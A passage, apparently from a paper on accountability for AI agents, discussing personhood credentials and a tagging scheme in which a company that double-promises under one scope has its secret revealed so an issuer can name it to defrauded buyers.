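Ford and Strauss compare their accounts to guests at a masked ball that admits no latecomers. The organisers can throw out a guest who misbehaves without removing the mask, and the guest can't come back in another costume. Such exclusion works well for spam and small sales, but it doesn't recover the money for a buyer who lost $50,000 because of a false promise of exclusivity. Adler and colleagues note that suing an agent's principal requires knowing who the principal is, which a personhood credential alone doesn't reveal.

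The issuer can keep each company's name next to H(s), the fingerprint of the company's secret s. The issuer doesn't know s, so it can't compute the company's tags or follow its promises. If the company makes two promises under one scope and the scheme reveals s, the issuer can match s to the fingerprint and tell the victims the company's name. No trusted operator has to read every promise in the log. But a seller that used a rented secret for its second promise would stay hidden, because its own secret would never be revealed.

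Buyers will often know the seller's name. A has to know whom to pay and where to find machine 7, and perhaps only one company rents out that machine, so a tag can't hide much about the seller from A. It can still keep competitors from learning who the company's customers are. A and B can each have an ordinary contract with a named company, while the public log contains only the tags. If the tags match, A already knows whom to sue and can use the match as evidence that whoever promised the slot to B used the same secret.
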